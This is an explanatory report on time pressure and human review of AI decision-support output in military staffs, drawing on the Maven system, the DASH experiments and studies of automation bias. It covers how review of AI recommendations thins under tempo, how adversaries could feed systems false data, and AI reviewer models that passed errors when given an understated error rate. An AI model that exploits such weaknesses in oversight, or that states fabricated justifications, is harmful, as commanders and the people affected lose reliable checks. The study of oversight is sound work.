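# Time Pressure and Reliance on AI Advice in Military Staffs

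## How a military staff plans, and where AI advice enters

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, prepare options and write orders for a commander. The commander's decisions rest on the staff's estimates of fuel and ammunition, its assessment of the enemy and its timetables. Software now does part of this work. An AI decision-support system uses AI to gather and analyse data and to suggest or draft decisions that a human then makes. The officers who receive its output must decide how much to check it. A check here means any act that could reveal an error, such as opening the source data or redoing a calculation.

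Checks take time, and headquarters rarely have enough of it. Time pressure means having less time for a decision than a careful person would want. Decision tempo is how fast a headquarters goes from new information to an order, and how often it does so. A commander who raises the tempo usually increases the time pressure on the staff, unless another part of the work gets faster.

### The seven steps

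The US Army plans using a seven-step method called the military decision-making process, which its *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) describes in detail. From the third step onwards, the process centres on courses of action, which are possible plans for carrying out a mission, prepared for comparison with one another.

| Step | What the staff does | Who normally checks, and how |
|---|---|---|
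| 1. Receipt of mission | Collects orders, maps and current figures; draws up a planning timetable | The commander, in a quick briefing on how each section has read the order |
| 2. Mission analysis | Works out tasks, enemy, terrain, resources, facts and assumptions | The commander, at a briefing that ends in approval or correction |
| 3. Course of action development | Sketches one or more possible plans | The planners, who ask whether each is feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete |
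| 4. Course of action analysis | Plays each plan through against the enemy's likely responses (the wargame) | Every staff section, for its own field |
| 5. Course of action comparison | Scores the plans against criteria fixed in step 2 | The staff sections together |
| 6. Course of action approval | Recommends a plan | The commander, who accepts, changes or rejects it |
| 7. Orders production | Turns the plan into a written order | The staff, comparing the parts of the order with each other; then the commander |

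Most of these checks consist of one person asking another a question. The commander's check in step 2 is better informed, because the commander works through the same problem separately while the staff does its analysis, and comes to the briefing with an answer to compare with theirs. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, explains that commanders who have done their own analysis can assess the staff's work quickly.

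Units keep checking the plan after the order is issued. Subordinate commanders explain back what they think they have to do, and then everyone rehearses. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, draws on years of watching units train and recalls a rehearsal at Hohenfels in Germany for a night attack on a town. Four companies had to take the same route. At the end, one company commander asked in what order they would march, and the senior officers realised that they had never settled it. The senior officers improvised an answer and left, and the company commanders stayed behind to fill other gaps in the plan among themselves. Pitts argues more broadly that a gap gets harder to repair the later it is found. A question is easy to resolve at the course of action briefing, but at the rehearsal it means amending the order, and some gaps are found only in the review after the fight.

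Pitts describes the wargame as the check that fades most easily. It tends to happen late at night, and the participants soon answer "no change" whenever the planner turns to their section. The planner gratefully writes that down, and on paper every section has examined the plan. These are one retired colonel's recollections, but the Army's own lessons centre complained in 2015 that units had lost the ability to plan in detail, and Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, was still introducing a handbook meant to reverse bad trends in exercises. Checks were sometimes only a formality before AI arrived, so a fair comparison sets AI-assisted staffs against real staffs, including tired ones.

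### Dividing the clock

Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters uses at most a third of the time between receiving a mission and starting it for this planning. It leaves the rest to subordinate units for their own planning and preparation.

Suppose a brigade receives a mission at 06:00 and must begin it at 06:00 the next day. The brigade staff may use a third of the 24 hours, or eight hours, so it must issue its order by 14:00. The battalions have the other 16 hours. Each battalion applies the same one-third rule, taking five hours and 20 minutes for itself and leaving its companies ten hours and 40 minutes.

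Pitts cites an Army manual that proposes spending 30 percent of the available time on mission analysis and 20 percent on developing courses of action. With eight hours, the brigade's staff would have two hours and 24 minutes for mission analysis and 96 minutes for developing courses of action. The staff has less time if the chief of staff uses one technique that the U.S. Army recommends, which is to set aside a quarter of the total time as a reserve before dividing the rest. The brigade then divides 18 hours instead of 24, and the staff's share falls to six.

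The rule also gives subordinate commanders time to check the plan. The company commander at Hohenfels found the missing march order because he had to carry out the plan and had seen it in time to think about it. A staff that overruns its third leaves people like him less time to find such errors. According to Pitts, inexperienced staffs consistently overran theirs.

When even a third is too much, the Army lets a commander shorten the process. The fastest way is to direct the staff to develop a single course of action, which the commander wargames mentally and hands back for refinement. But this leaves nothing to compare in step 5 and, at least at first, limits step 4 to what one person can imagine. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported that units often go further and drop whole steps, and most trainers at the Army's combat training centres thought this often harmed the mission.

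A division in large-scale combat operations (LSCO) may never work through the seven steps from start to finish. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* describes daily meetings that serve the same functions. An update briefing serves as a small mission analysis, a working group develops courses of action, and amendments to the order go out every day. By comparison, the brigade with eight clear hours has fairly good conditions for planning.

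### What the software does

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has published the most usable description of these systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, list six functions:

- ingest data of many kinds, from sensor reports to social media, into one knowledge base;
- generate information suited to a particular user's job;
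- enable users to build their own displays and reports;
- automate steps in carrying out a decision;
- share the knowledge base with other authorised users;
- interface directly with existing military systems.

The "generate" and "automate" functions matter most for reliance. Such a system can report likely threats to an artillery officer at a corps headquarters, rank them and suggest which units should engage them. Once a human approves, it can send the target data and the fire orders to the guns. The approval comes between the two functions and may be the last point at which anyone can notice a mistake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco rightly call retyping data from one system into another slow and error-prone, but when the "interface" function removes that step, it also removes an occasion for an officer to see the figures.

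Their main example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up the selection of targets. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, with poor results. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting, and 20 people were doing work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Maven has since spread well beyond the corps, with about 20,000 active users in 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol linked the jump to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. His figure includes both people who glance at a map display and people who approve targets, so it measures how widely the military has adopted the software, not how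 closely anyone checks it.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending such systems beyond targeting to ammunition supply and to the 72-hour cycle in which American headquarters plan air strikes. For ammunition, Maven would continuously update a draft order for a commander to review and send, so much of the human work would be reviewing the draft.

AI systems give officers different kinds of output, and the checks that could catch errors differ too. Targeting software detects objects in imagery and other data and nominates them as targets. To check a nomination, someone has to look at the underlying image or report, ask what the object is and whether it is still there, and compare its location with the list of protected sites.

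The Army is experimenting with software that computes courses of action. One example is COA-GPT, which the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) presents as a tool for real-time planning. A computed plan combines many claims about distances, speeds, force ratios and enemy behaviour. An officer can recalculate some of these, but others are guesses about people. CSET distinguishes sharply between predictions that rest on physical laws and predictions of what humans will do, for which accurate models do not exist.

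AI advice can also be text, such as summaries, reports and draft orders written by a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. CSET warns that these models can state wrong information confidently and make up justifications for it, so a well-written explanation is poor evidence that the content is right. A more useful check is to open the document the claim is supposed to come from. Some advice combines text with other kinds of output. For example, a language model may write the text around a route that another program has computed, and the reader then has to check both.

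### A wrong travel time

An invented example will help define the remaining terms. A captain on the brigade staff receives a movement plan drafted by software. Under the plan, a battalion will travel 60 kilometres to an enemy obstacle in two hours. The software assumed a speed of 30 kilometres an hour, which is reasonable on good roads. But the route follows tracks on which the column will manage only 20, so the march will take three hours.

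The check is dull, but the captain could find the error in a few minutes with a map and the Army's staff guide, which has tables of planning speeds and of the time a column needs to pass a point. If nobody checks, the battalion arrives an hour late, perhaps after the artillery has fired the smoke meant to hide it. Pitts lists weak analysis of time and distance as a common fault of human planners, and smoke fired before the troops are ready as one result of an incomplete plan.

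Reliance means acting on the machine's output, as the captain would by copying the two hours into the order. Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and either can occur without the other. A captain who thinks little of the software may still use its number because the order is due in ten minutes. Reliance is not wrong in itself. If the figure had been right, copying it would have been a sensible way to save time.

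Reliance on AI advice becomes over-reliance when the advice is wrong and a feasible check would have shown the error. A captain who accepts wrong advice despite having the map, the table and five spare minutes to check it has over-relied. Without those five minutes, the verdict is less clear, because the check may not have been feasible, and the blame shifts towards whoever set the timetable. The same applies to an error in a road survey that nobody in the headquarters could have verified. Fewer checks are feasible as time gets shorter, so over-reliance in this strict sense could fall while the number of wrong orders rises. Anyone who reports one figure should also report the other. Feasibility is also partly a matter of judgement, and critics with hindsight will tend to count more checks as feasible.

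Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The narrower definition is useful because it separates the habit from its result in a given case. A captain who consults the speed table, misreads it and accepts the two-hour figure has followed wrong advice without showing automation bias.

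The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice from the machine, as when the captain copies the travel time. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, suppose the planning software normally flags bridges too weak for tanks but misses one on this route, and the captain sees no flag and never looks up the bridge. Errors of omission are harder to notice afterwards because there was no advice to question.

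People also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that is better than their own judgement. If a captain remembers one bad draft and replaces a correct three-hour figure with a guess of two, the battalion is late in this case too. Kahn and colleagues treat the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system as a case where bias against the automation led to harm. A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of careful review unless someone also knows how much of the rejected advice was right.

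Rubber-stamping is formal human approval without a check that could have led to refusal. Suppose the operations officer signs the captain's plan along with 30 other documents and never opens the route. The file now records that a human approved the plan. This would be rubber-stamping even if the travel time had been correct, because the officer would have signed either way. A tired staff's "no change" in a wargame comes close to this, even though no software is involved.

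Time pressure can make the captain's order wrong in more than one way. The captain may copy the machine's two-hour figure without checking it, or may redo the sum, make a mistake, and replace a correct figure with a wrong one. Only the first error comes from relying on the machine, but an observer who looked only at the accuracy of the orders could not tell the two apart. Time pressure also does not always increase reliance on the machine. Kahn and colleagues note that time constraints, workload and stress can either worsen or reduce automation bias.

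## Less time and more output: how the time for each check shrinks

The captain with the wrong travel time needed a map, a speed table and a few minutes to find the error. Whether a staff has a few minutes for everything its software produces depends on three quantities:

time per check = reviewers × minutes available ÷ outputs to review

Suppose three officers have an hour to review 30 outputs, which might be target nominations, march tables or paragraphs of a draft order. Together they have 180 minutes, or six minutes per output. If the commander wants the order half an hour sooner, they have three minutes per output. If the software also produces 60 outputs instead of 30, they have 90 seconds. If one officer then leaves for another job, the remaining two have one minute. Together, these changes cut the time per check to a sixth, although none of them looks drastic on its own.

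This average usually overstates the time available for each check, because it assumes that the officers do nothing except review and that each output needs only one reader. Many checks also take a minimum amount of time. If it takes three minutes to open the source image and compare the location with the list of protected sites, an average of 90 seconds per target lets officers either check half the targets properly and the rest not at all, or glance at all of them.

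### Where the haste comes from

Some of the time pressure comes from the enemy. A plan to strike a column of vehicles loses its value once the column has driven off. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, argues that better surveillance and heavier firepower oblige a force to keep a higher tempo than its opponent. Gallitelli applies a principle of naval warfare, striking effectively first, to fighting on land and in the air.

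Surveillance and firepower also threaten the headquarters. A command post that stays in one place may come under fire, so it has to move, and officers can review little while they are taking down tents and driving. Suppose the brigade that had eight hours to write its order must move once and loses two of them. If the deadline does not change, the staff has two fewer hours for the remaining work, including the review, which usually comes last.

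The headquarters above normally sets the deadline, and if it uses more than its third of the available time, it leaves less for the staffs below it. A staff at the bottom of this chain may be rushed by a late order even when the enemy is not moving fast.

The theory behind much of this haste comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in Korea. Boyd described combat as a loop of four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees the other aircraft, works out what its movement means, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it. By then the situation has changed, so the pilot has to look again.

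The loop gives the faster side a growing advantage. If one pilot completes it in two seconds and the other needs five, the slower pilot responds to a position the faster one has already left. The slower pilot's moves fail, and the resulting confusion slows the next decision further. Boyd spent two decades extending the idea from single aircraft to whole armies. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces its influence on the US Army's 1982 doctrine and the Marine Corps' 1989 manual.

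The short version of the argument for faster decisions is still widely used. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the side with the faster decision cycle can in effect lap the slower one. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force article, presents deciding faster than any adversary as an imperative.

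Raska objects that this leaves out orientation, the stage Boyd cared about most, in which people draw on experience, training and culture to decide what the facts mean. Boyd thought that the real advantage came from disrupting the enemy's orientation, not from speed alone. Raska fears that armies will hand this stage to software trained on past data, whose assumptions nobody in the headquarters can see. Officers may then be unable to check the software's sources or logic in the time they have. An enemy can exploit this by feeding the software false information, and one's own side then suffers the confusion that Boyd wanted to inflict on the enemy.

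Raska's evidence is mostly conceptual, and he calls the fully AI-driven loop largely theoretical so far. But the objection holds in simple cases. If the captain's order goes out an hour earlier with the wrong travel time in it, the brigade has completed its loop faster and still sends the battalion to the obstacle late. His history also includes a precedent from the Vietnam War, when American fighter crews did poorly despite having radar and guided missiles. The US Navy responded in 1969 with Top Gun, a programme of realistic combat training that improved results by teaching pilots to read a fight better.

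Boyd's argument is also about relative speed. It gives a headquarters a reason to act faster than its opponent, but it doesn't justify cutting a ten-minute review to one minute when the opponent takes a day to respond. It hardly applies to decisions where no opponent is competing to act first, such as whether to strike a building that will still be there tomorrow.

Like the theory, US policy pushes for speed. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy issued by the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told senior leaders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. He considers moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

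The department's chief AI office must set metrics for how fast seven lead projects deploy their software and for their operational cycle times, and report on them to the Deputy Secretary every month. One of the seven, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where leaders should eliminate "blockers".

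Most of this concerns how fast the department buys and fields software, not how fast an officer must approve a target, though the two are sometimes connected. Hegseth asked for measures of "mission impact", which could include errors, but he set no specific measure of how long people spend reviewing outputs or how many mistakes they catch. A project leader whose superiors see a cycle time every month has a reason to shorten the review, because that improves the reported time. Frequent model changes also make reviewing harder, because an officer who has learned where one model tends to go wrong has to learn it again with the next.

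Speakers at a Washington hearing in September raised the same worry about targeting, Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

### Fewer reviewers and a shorter planning cycle

Software also lets a headquarters do the work with fewer people, which lowers the first number in the formula. The best-known case is 20 people using Maven to do the work of 2,000. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) explains where the comparison comes from. Probasco's team interviewed members of the XVIII Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one of the Scarlet Dragon exercises in which the corps developed Maven. These exercises begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

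Probasco found that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion. Many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history, and it could draw on more than 2,000 staff. However, the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it measures how efficiently each cell processed targets, not how many errors it caught.

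Few of the 1,980 people no longer needed with Maven had checking as their job. Without Maven, much of the work consists of collecting data, seeking permissions and passing information by hand from one office to the next. Still, anyone who handles a target file might notice something odd in it, so having fewer people handle it leaves fewer chances to spot a problem.

Probasco also reports that the Army wants its firing units to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a single cell of 20 people made all of these decisions and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. With 2,000 people, each would get two hours. American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Al-Monitor (2026), so totals on this scale already occur, though many more than 20 people must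 have worked on those targets.

Planning air strikes takes longer. American headquarters plan each day of flying in a 72-hour cycle. This cycle dates from the Vietnam War, and current manuals still prescribe it. A cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets, and each target needs a suitable weapon, an aircraft to carry it, a crew, fuel from a tanker and often an escort. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want to shorten the cycle, set out what software could do at each stage.

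| Stage | Hours before flying starts | What planners do | What software would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's aims into directions for the air force | Outside the proposal |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Nominate and rank targets | One shared database replaces spreadsheets and slides |
| Weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | Match weapons to targets, then schedule aircraft, crews and tankers | People still choose weapons; software drafts the schedule |
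| Order production | 18 to 12 | Write out call signs, radio frequencies, routes and refuelling | Software writes the order; people review and approve it |

The proposal was made because the present cycle responds badly to change. The target list locks 36 hours before flying starts. Adding a target after that means taking an aircraft from another mission, which disrupts the refuelling plan and, in turn, further missions. One author saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days for strikes on targets that had suddenly become urgent.

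Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the scheduling problem to the one parcel companies solve every day, and expect software to produce a schedule in minutes. With review and corrections, the allocation work might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. Producing the order would take only as long as people need to review and approve it. These are estimates for a system that does not yet exist.

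If they are right, the remaining planners will spend most of their time on review. A planner who builds a schedule by hand checks it along the way, because somebody will notice if a tanker is entered in two places on the same spreadsheet. A planner who receives a finished schedule has to look for the conflict on purpose. Some of the hours that the software saves were therefore spent on checking, though nobody recorded them that way.

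However, a shared database would prevent many of the errors that arise because commands now keep separate copies of the target list, which become inconsistent. If planners move a building to the no-strike list while another office works from yesterday's version, aircraft may attack the building. With fewer errors to find, a staff could manage with fewer checks. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may come to believe that the system "already cross-checks everything" and stop verifying information themselves.

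### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published figures on how fast people and software each produce plans, from a series of experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The first three took place in 2025. The participants were mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets during a fight. In each sprint, which lasted about two weeks, programmers from several companies and the Air Force worked alongside the battle managers, built tools for one type of decision and tested them in simulated combat. Battle managers work in minutes, while an Army brigade plans over hours, so their times do not apply directly to a brigade staff.

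DASH-1, held in April, examined which actions towards a given object are possible, permissible and desirable. The object might be an enemy unit to attack or a friendly aircraft to refuel. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with software from four companies and an Air Force team.

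With the software, the average decision took a seventh as long. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate similar to theirs. The crews always used the software second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Henley also gives ratios without the underlying counts. But if crew size and session length stayed the same, tripling the number of valid solutions left a third as much time for each, not counting the invalid ones.

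DASH-2 followed in July, with six companies and one military team. The task was to choose the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. This can be slow because a strike may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them.

Air Force officers have given different figures for how much faster the software was than human staff in DASH-2. Major General Robert Claude, who helps to lead the programme, told reporters that human staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converts this into a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put the speed-up at only 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management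 decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The officers were probably measuring different things. Both figures describe how fast the software made recommendations and exclude the time a person would need to check them.

According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two of the vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, or roughly 300 solutions per problem.

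Officials also gave two accounts of quality that seem contradictory. The official article described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", while the general said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Such a plan looks sensible on the screen, so to reject it, a reviewer has to know how the weapon finds its target and check the forecast.

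Both accounts can be true. "On par" compares the software with people who also made mistakes, without specifying how many. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that software error rates were "commensurate with human error". He said about 70 percent of one vendor's recommendations were viable and valid. Suppose 30 percent of the human plans were also bad. A human team that makes three plans would then produce about one bad one, and software that makes ten would produce three. At 6,000 solutions, there would be 1,800 bad ones. The error rate is the same in each case, but the general was thinking about someone having to approve the plans and would have good reason to worry about the totals.

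The Air Force did not give a human error rate for DASH-2, so this explanation is likely but not certain. The two men may also have been thinking of different vendors.

Ohlund added that a single fix to that vendor's algorithm would have raised the valid share from about 70 percent to more than 90, so roughly two thirds of its bad recommendations had one common cause. A reviewer who knows about such a flaw can settle many plans at once with one question. But comparing the plans with each other does not help a reviewer who is unaware of it, because the same factor may be missing from all of them.

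DASH-3 took place in the autumn, with American, Canadian and British participants and again seven teams of developers. The problems ranged more widely, from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. This time the software did better than people on quality as well as speed. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 percent of the best system's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with only 48 percent of the human participants' options. The software needed less than a minute, while the human participants took around 19 minutes.

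Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports an interview in which Ohlund explained why the human score was so low. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missile and jammer performance, but under pressure people forgot or misremembered them. The organisers wanted that pressure, and Ohlund said participants "have to be stressed".

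The 97 percent figure also comes from the best of several systems. Its developers had reformatted all the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so that the software could read them, which a headquarters receiving messy reports at night may not be able to do. The test only partly covered weather, which had caused the fault in the general's example, because the simulation could not fully include it and people added events such as airfield closures by hand. Producing a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

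Even so, the result complicates the case for human checking. People who produced valid plans only 48 percent of the time, under stress and on unfamiliar problems, may not be good at spotting the three bad plans in every hundred from the best system. They might also "correct" a sound plan and make it worse. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, so the 48 percent doesn't directly measure how well they would have reviewed plans. But the comparison suggests that extra time helps little if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to use it.

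One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using them as drafts is sensible, provided someone has time to do the remaining work.

### Two sums about the saved time

Checking the 6,000 solutions from DASH-2 at one minute each would take 100 staff-hours. The Air Force would have needed 100 reviewers to keep up with the software during the hour it worked.

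The software ranked its recommendations, so a battle manager would look only at the top few for each problem. This makes the workload manageable, but the ranking itself also needs checking. If it ignores the weather, it may put ten unsuitable weapons at the top and a suitable one at number 200, where no one will see it. A reviewer who correctly rejects all ten is then left without a plan.

The general's figures give more reason for hope if the time saved goes to checking. People needed about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, and the software needed about eight seconds to produce ten. If one reviewer spent all of the remaining 952 seconds checking, each of the ten plans would get about 95 seconds. The team would then have ten checked plans in the time it used to take to produce three.

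The best reply to the worry that people will have less time for each check is that software takes over the slow work of producing a plan, so people can spend that time judging it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that, with ammunition deliveries, staff could use the saved time either to respond faster or to review plans and explore alternatives more thoroughly than they can now. At least one brigade has reported gaining time for judgement.

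The time the software saves can go to checking its plans only if the deadline allows it and the reviewers keep their posts. If the commander sees that plans are ready in eight seconds and asks for a decision in two minutes, a lone reviewer has about 11 seconds for each plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see how fast the software works may underestimate the time and people that a judgement still requires. A headquarters that justified buying the software by cutting posts has fewer people to check the plans, which uses up the time saved.

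The number of plans matters just as much. In the old process, 16 minutes for three plans gave the team five minutes and 20 seconds to build and check each one. The 95 seconds now available for each check is less than a third of that. If the team asked the software for only three plans, team members would have five minutes and 17 seconds for each, almost as long as before, and could spend all of it on checking.

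A reviewer can catch the infrared error in 95 seconds if they have the forecast open on a second screen and know which weapons need a clear sky, but probably not if they have to telephone the weather section. The captain's travel-time check would also take too long, unless the speed table was already on the desk.

The follow-up experiments suggest that operators with a queue of work use the time they save to complete more tasks. In May 2026 the Air Force and the Space Force linked three kinds of tool into one workflow that identified an object, matched weapons or other capabilities to it and proposed courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the software, the team completed five or six in that time.

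On those figures, the time for each tasking fell from most of an hour to about ten minutes, including any checking. This is one officer's recollection, and ten minutes may have been plenty. But the team used the time it saved to do more taskings. In a later sprint, the Air Force collected data on participants' workload. The research lead, Elizabeth Frost, said that operators were still setting priorities "under intense time pressure" (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

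## What reviewers do when time runs short

A reviewer who has 90 seconds for a check that takes three minutes can skip it, do part of it or miss the deadline. Skipping it is sometimes right, because a staff that recalculated every figure in every draft would send its order too late for anyone to use.

### When a check is worth the time

A check pays when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of the delay it causes:

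p · d · L > k · t

On the left, p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds an existing error, and L is the loss if the staff acts on the error. On the right, t is the time the check takes in minutes, and k is the loss from each minute of delay. L and k must use the same unit, such as money or hours lost to the mission.

Suppose 5 percent of the software's march tables contain a serious error, a ten-minute check finds four out of five of these errors, and acting on one does 1,000 units of harm. The check then prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 units of harm on average, so it is worth doing if each minute of delay does less than 4 units of harm. If a better version of the software makes serious errors in only 2 percent of the tables, the check prevents 16 units on average and is worth doing only if each minute of delay does less than 1.6.

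In a headquarters where a minute is worth 3 units, the staff should therefore check the first version's tables and pass the second version's unchecked. Officers who stop checking when they get the second version are responding correctly to better software, though an observer might call it automation bias. If the enemy came closer and a minute became worth 5 units, they would be right to stop checking the first version's tables too, so less checking is not in itself a bias. Some wrong tables will get through, and each will count as over-reliance if ten minutes were available, even though the policy of not checking was sound.

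The harm done by a minute's delay is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate. With a fixed deadline, a delay does no harm until the deadline and may do a great deal after it. Before the deadline, an officer who does one check has less time for others. A two-minute check that saves 20 units is worth 10 units a minute and should come before the ten-minute check of the march table, which is worth 4.

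The rule leads to bad choices when people put the wrong numbers into it. If officers believe that the software gets 2 percent of its tables wrong when the true figure is 5 percent, and each minute of delay loses 3 units, they skip a check that would have lost 30 units and saved 40. A mistake about urgency can be worse. Suppose the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, so each minute of delay loses half a unit, but the staff works as if it loses 5. They then skip a check that would have lost 5 units and saved 40.

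The rule treats a check as something an officer either does or skips. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) lets the reviewer choose how long to look. In its main example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten minutes to repair it, while an error that gets through takes someone else 600 minutes to deal with. Checking is then worth the time only if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts are wrong. Above that level, a reviewer who knows the true error rate spends less time looking as the software improves, so errors still get through in 0.85 percent of drafts. Better software therefore makes the work faster, but it makes the work more accurate only once its error rate is below that level and drafts can go unchecked.

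In this model, time pressure makes each minute of the reviewer's time more valuable. If a minute becomes twice as valuable, the break-even error rate roughly doubles, to 1.7 percent, and so does the share of drafts in which an error gets through. This happens even though the reviewer has no bias and no false beliefs.

Misjudging how often the software errs adds to the damage. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task, but the organisation loses about 33 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who thinks the software errs ten times as often as it does wastes only about seven minutes. (The first figure applies when more than 8.5 percent of drafts are wrong.) Underestimating the error rate, the hurried reviewer's mistake, is also harder to notice, because the time saved is visible immediately while the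 errors appear later, often in someone else's work.

A staff would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent. It would have to start the count again with each new model.

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, which checked figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafting AI's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The reviewers were software with explicit costs in their instructions, and people may behave differently.

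People do seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in roughly this way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, participants accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In hard mazes the explanation helped, because following it was much less work than solving the maze. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. The studies varied difficulty and pay rather than the deadline, but a deadline also makes checking more burdensome, so their account implies that people should check less under one.

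Trying harder does not always improve decisions made under time pressure. *When time is money* reports two experiments in which participants chose between gambles, in some cases with a cost for every moment of delay. They mostly adapted well, but when delay had a cost, they could expect to win less if the goal was accuracy than if it was to save effort. An order to be thorough can make a hurried staff's decisions worse if the commander gives it no more time.

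### Four ways of coping

Few officers work out p and k before they open a file. Much of the psychological research on what hurried people do in practice goes back to James G. Miller's 1960 work on information overload. Miller proposed that as more information arrives, a person's output at first keeps up, then levels off and finally falls. He also listed adjustments people make as they approach their limit, and later researchers found that people use some of the same ones to meet a deadline.

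One response is to work faster, which is called acceleration. The captain still reads every row of the march table but spends two seconds on each instead of four. Ben Zur and Breznitz found acceleration in *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior* (1981), in which 36 people chose between pairs of gambles with 8, 16 or 32 seconds for each choice.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, measured how much time people gain by working faster. Sixteen students chose among four gambles on a screen that hid each number behind a box until they moved the mouse over it. The computer recorded which boxes they opened and for how long. Without a time limit, they opened 35 boxes on average and spent 0.67 seconds on each. With a limit of 15 seconds, they opened 16.7 boxes and spent 0.49 seconds on each. At their usual pace they would have opened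 about 12 boxes in the same viewing time, so working faster gained them four or five. They still opened fewer than half as many boxes as they did without a limit.

Working faster may help a staff even less. An officer can read faster, but images will take just as long to load, and the weather section just as long to answer the phone.

Filtering means attending only to what seems important. The captain checks when the battalion reaches the obstacle and ignores the rest stops. Peter Wright's classic study, *The harassed decision maker* (1974), found that people under time pressure concentrated on negative information and neglected the positive. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, note that other experiments found the reverse. They explain the conflict by differences between the tasks, since people kept whatever information mattered most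 to the choice.

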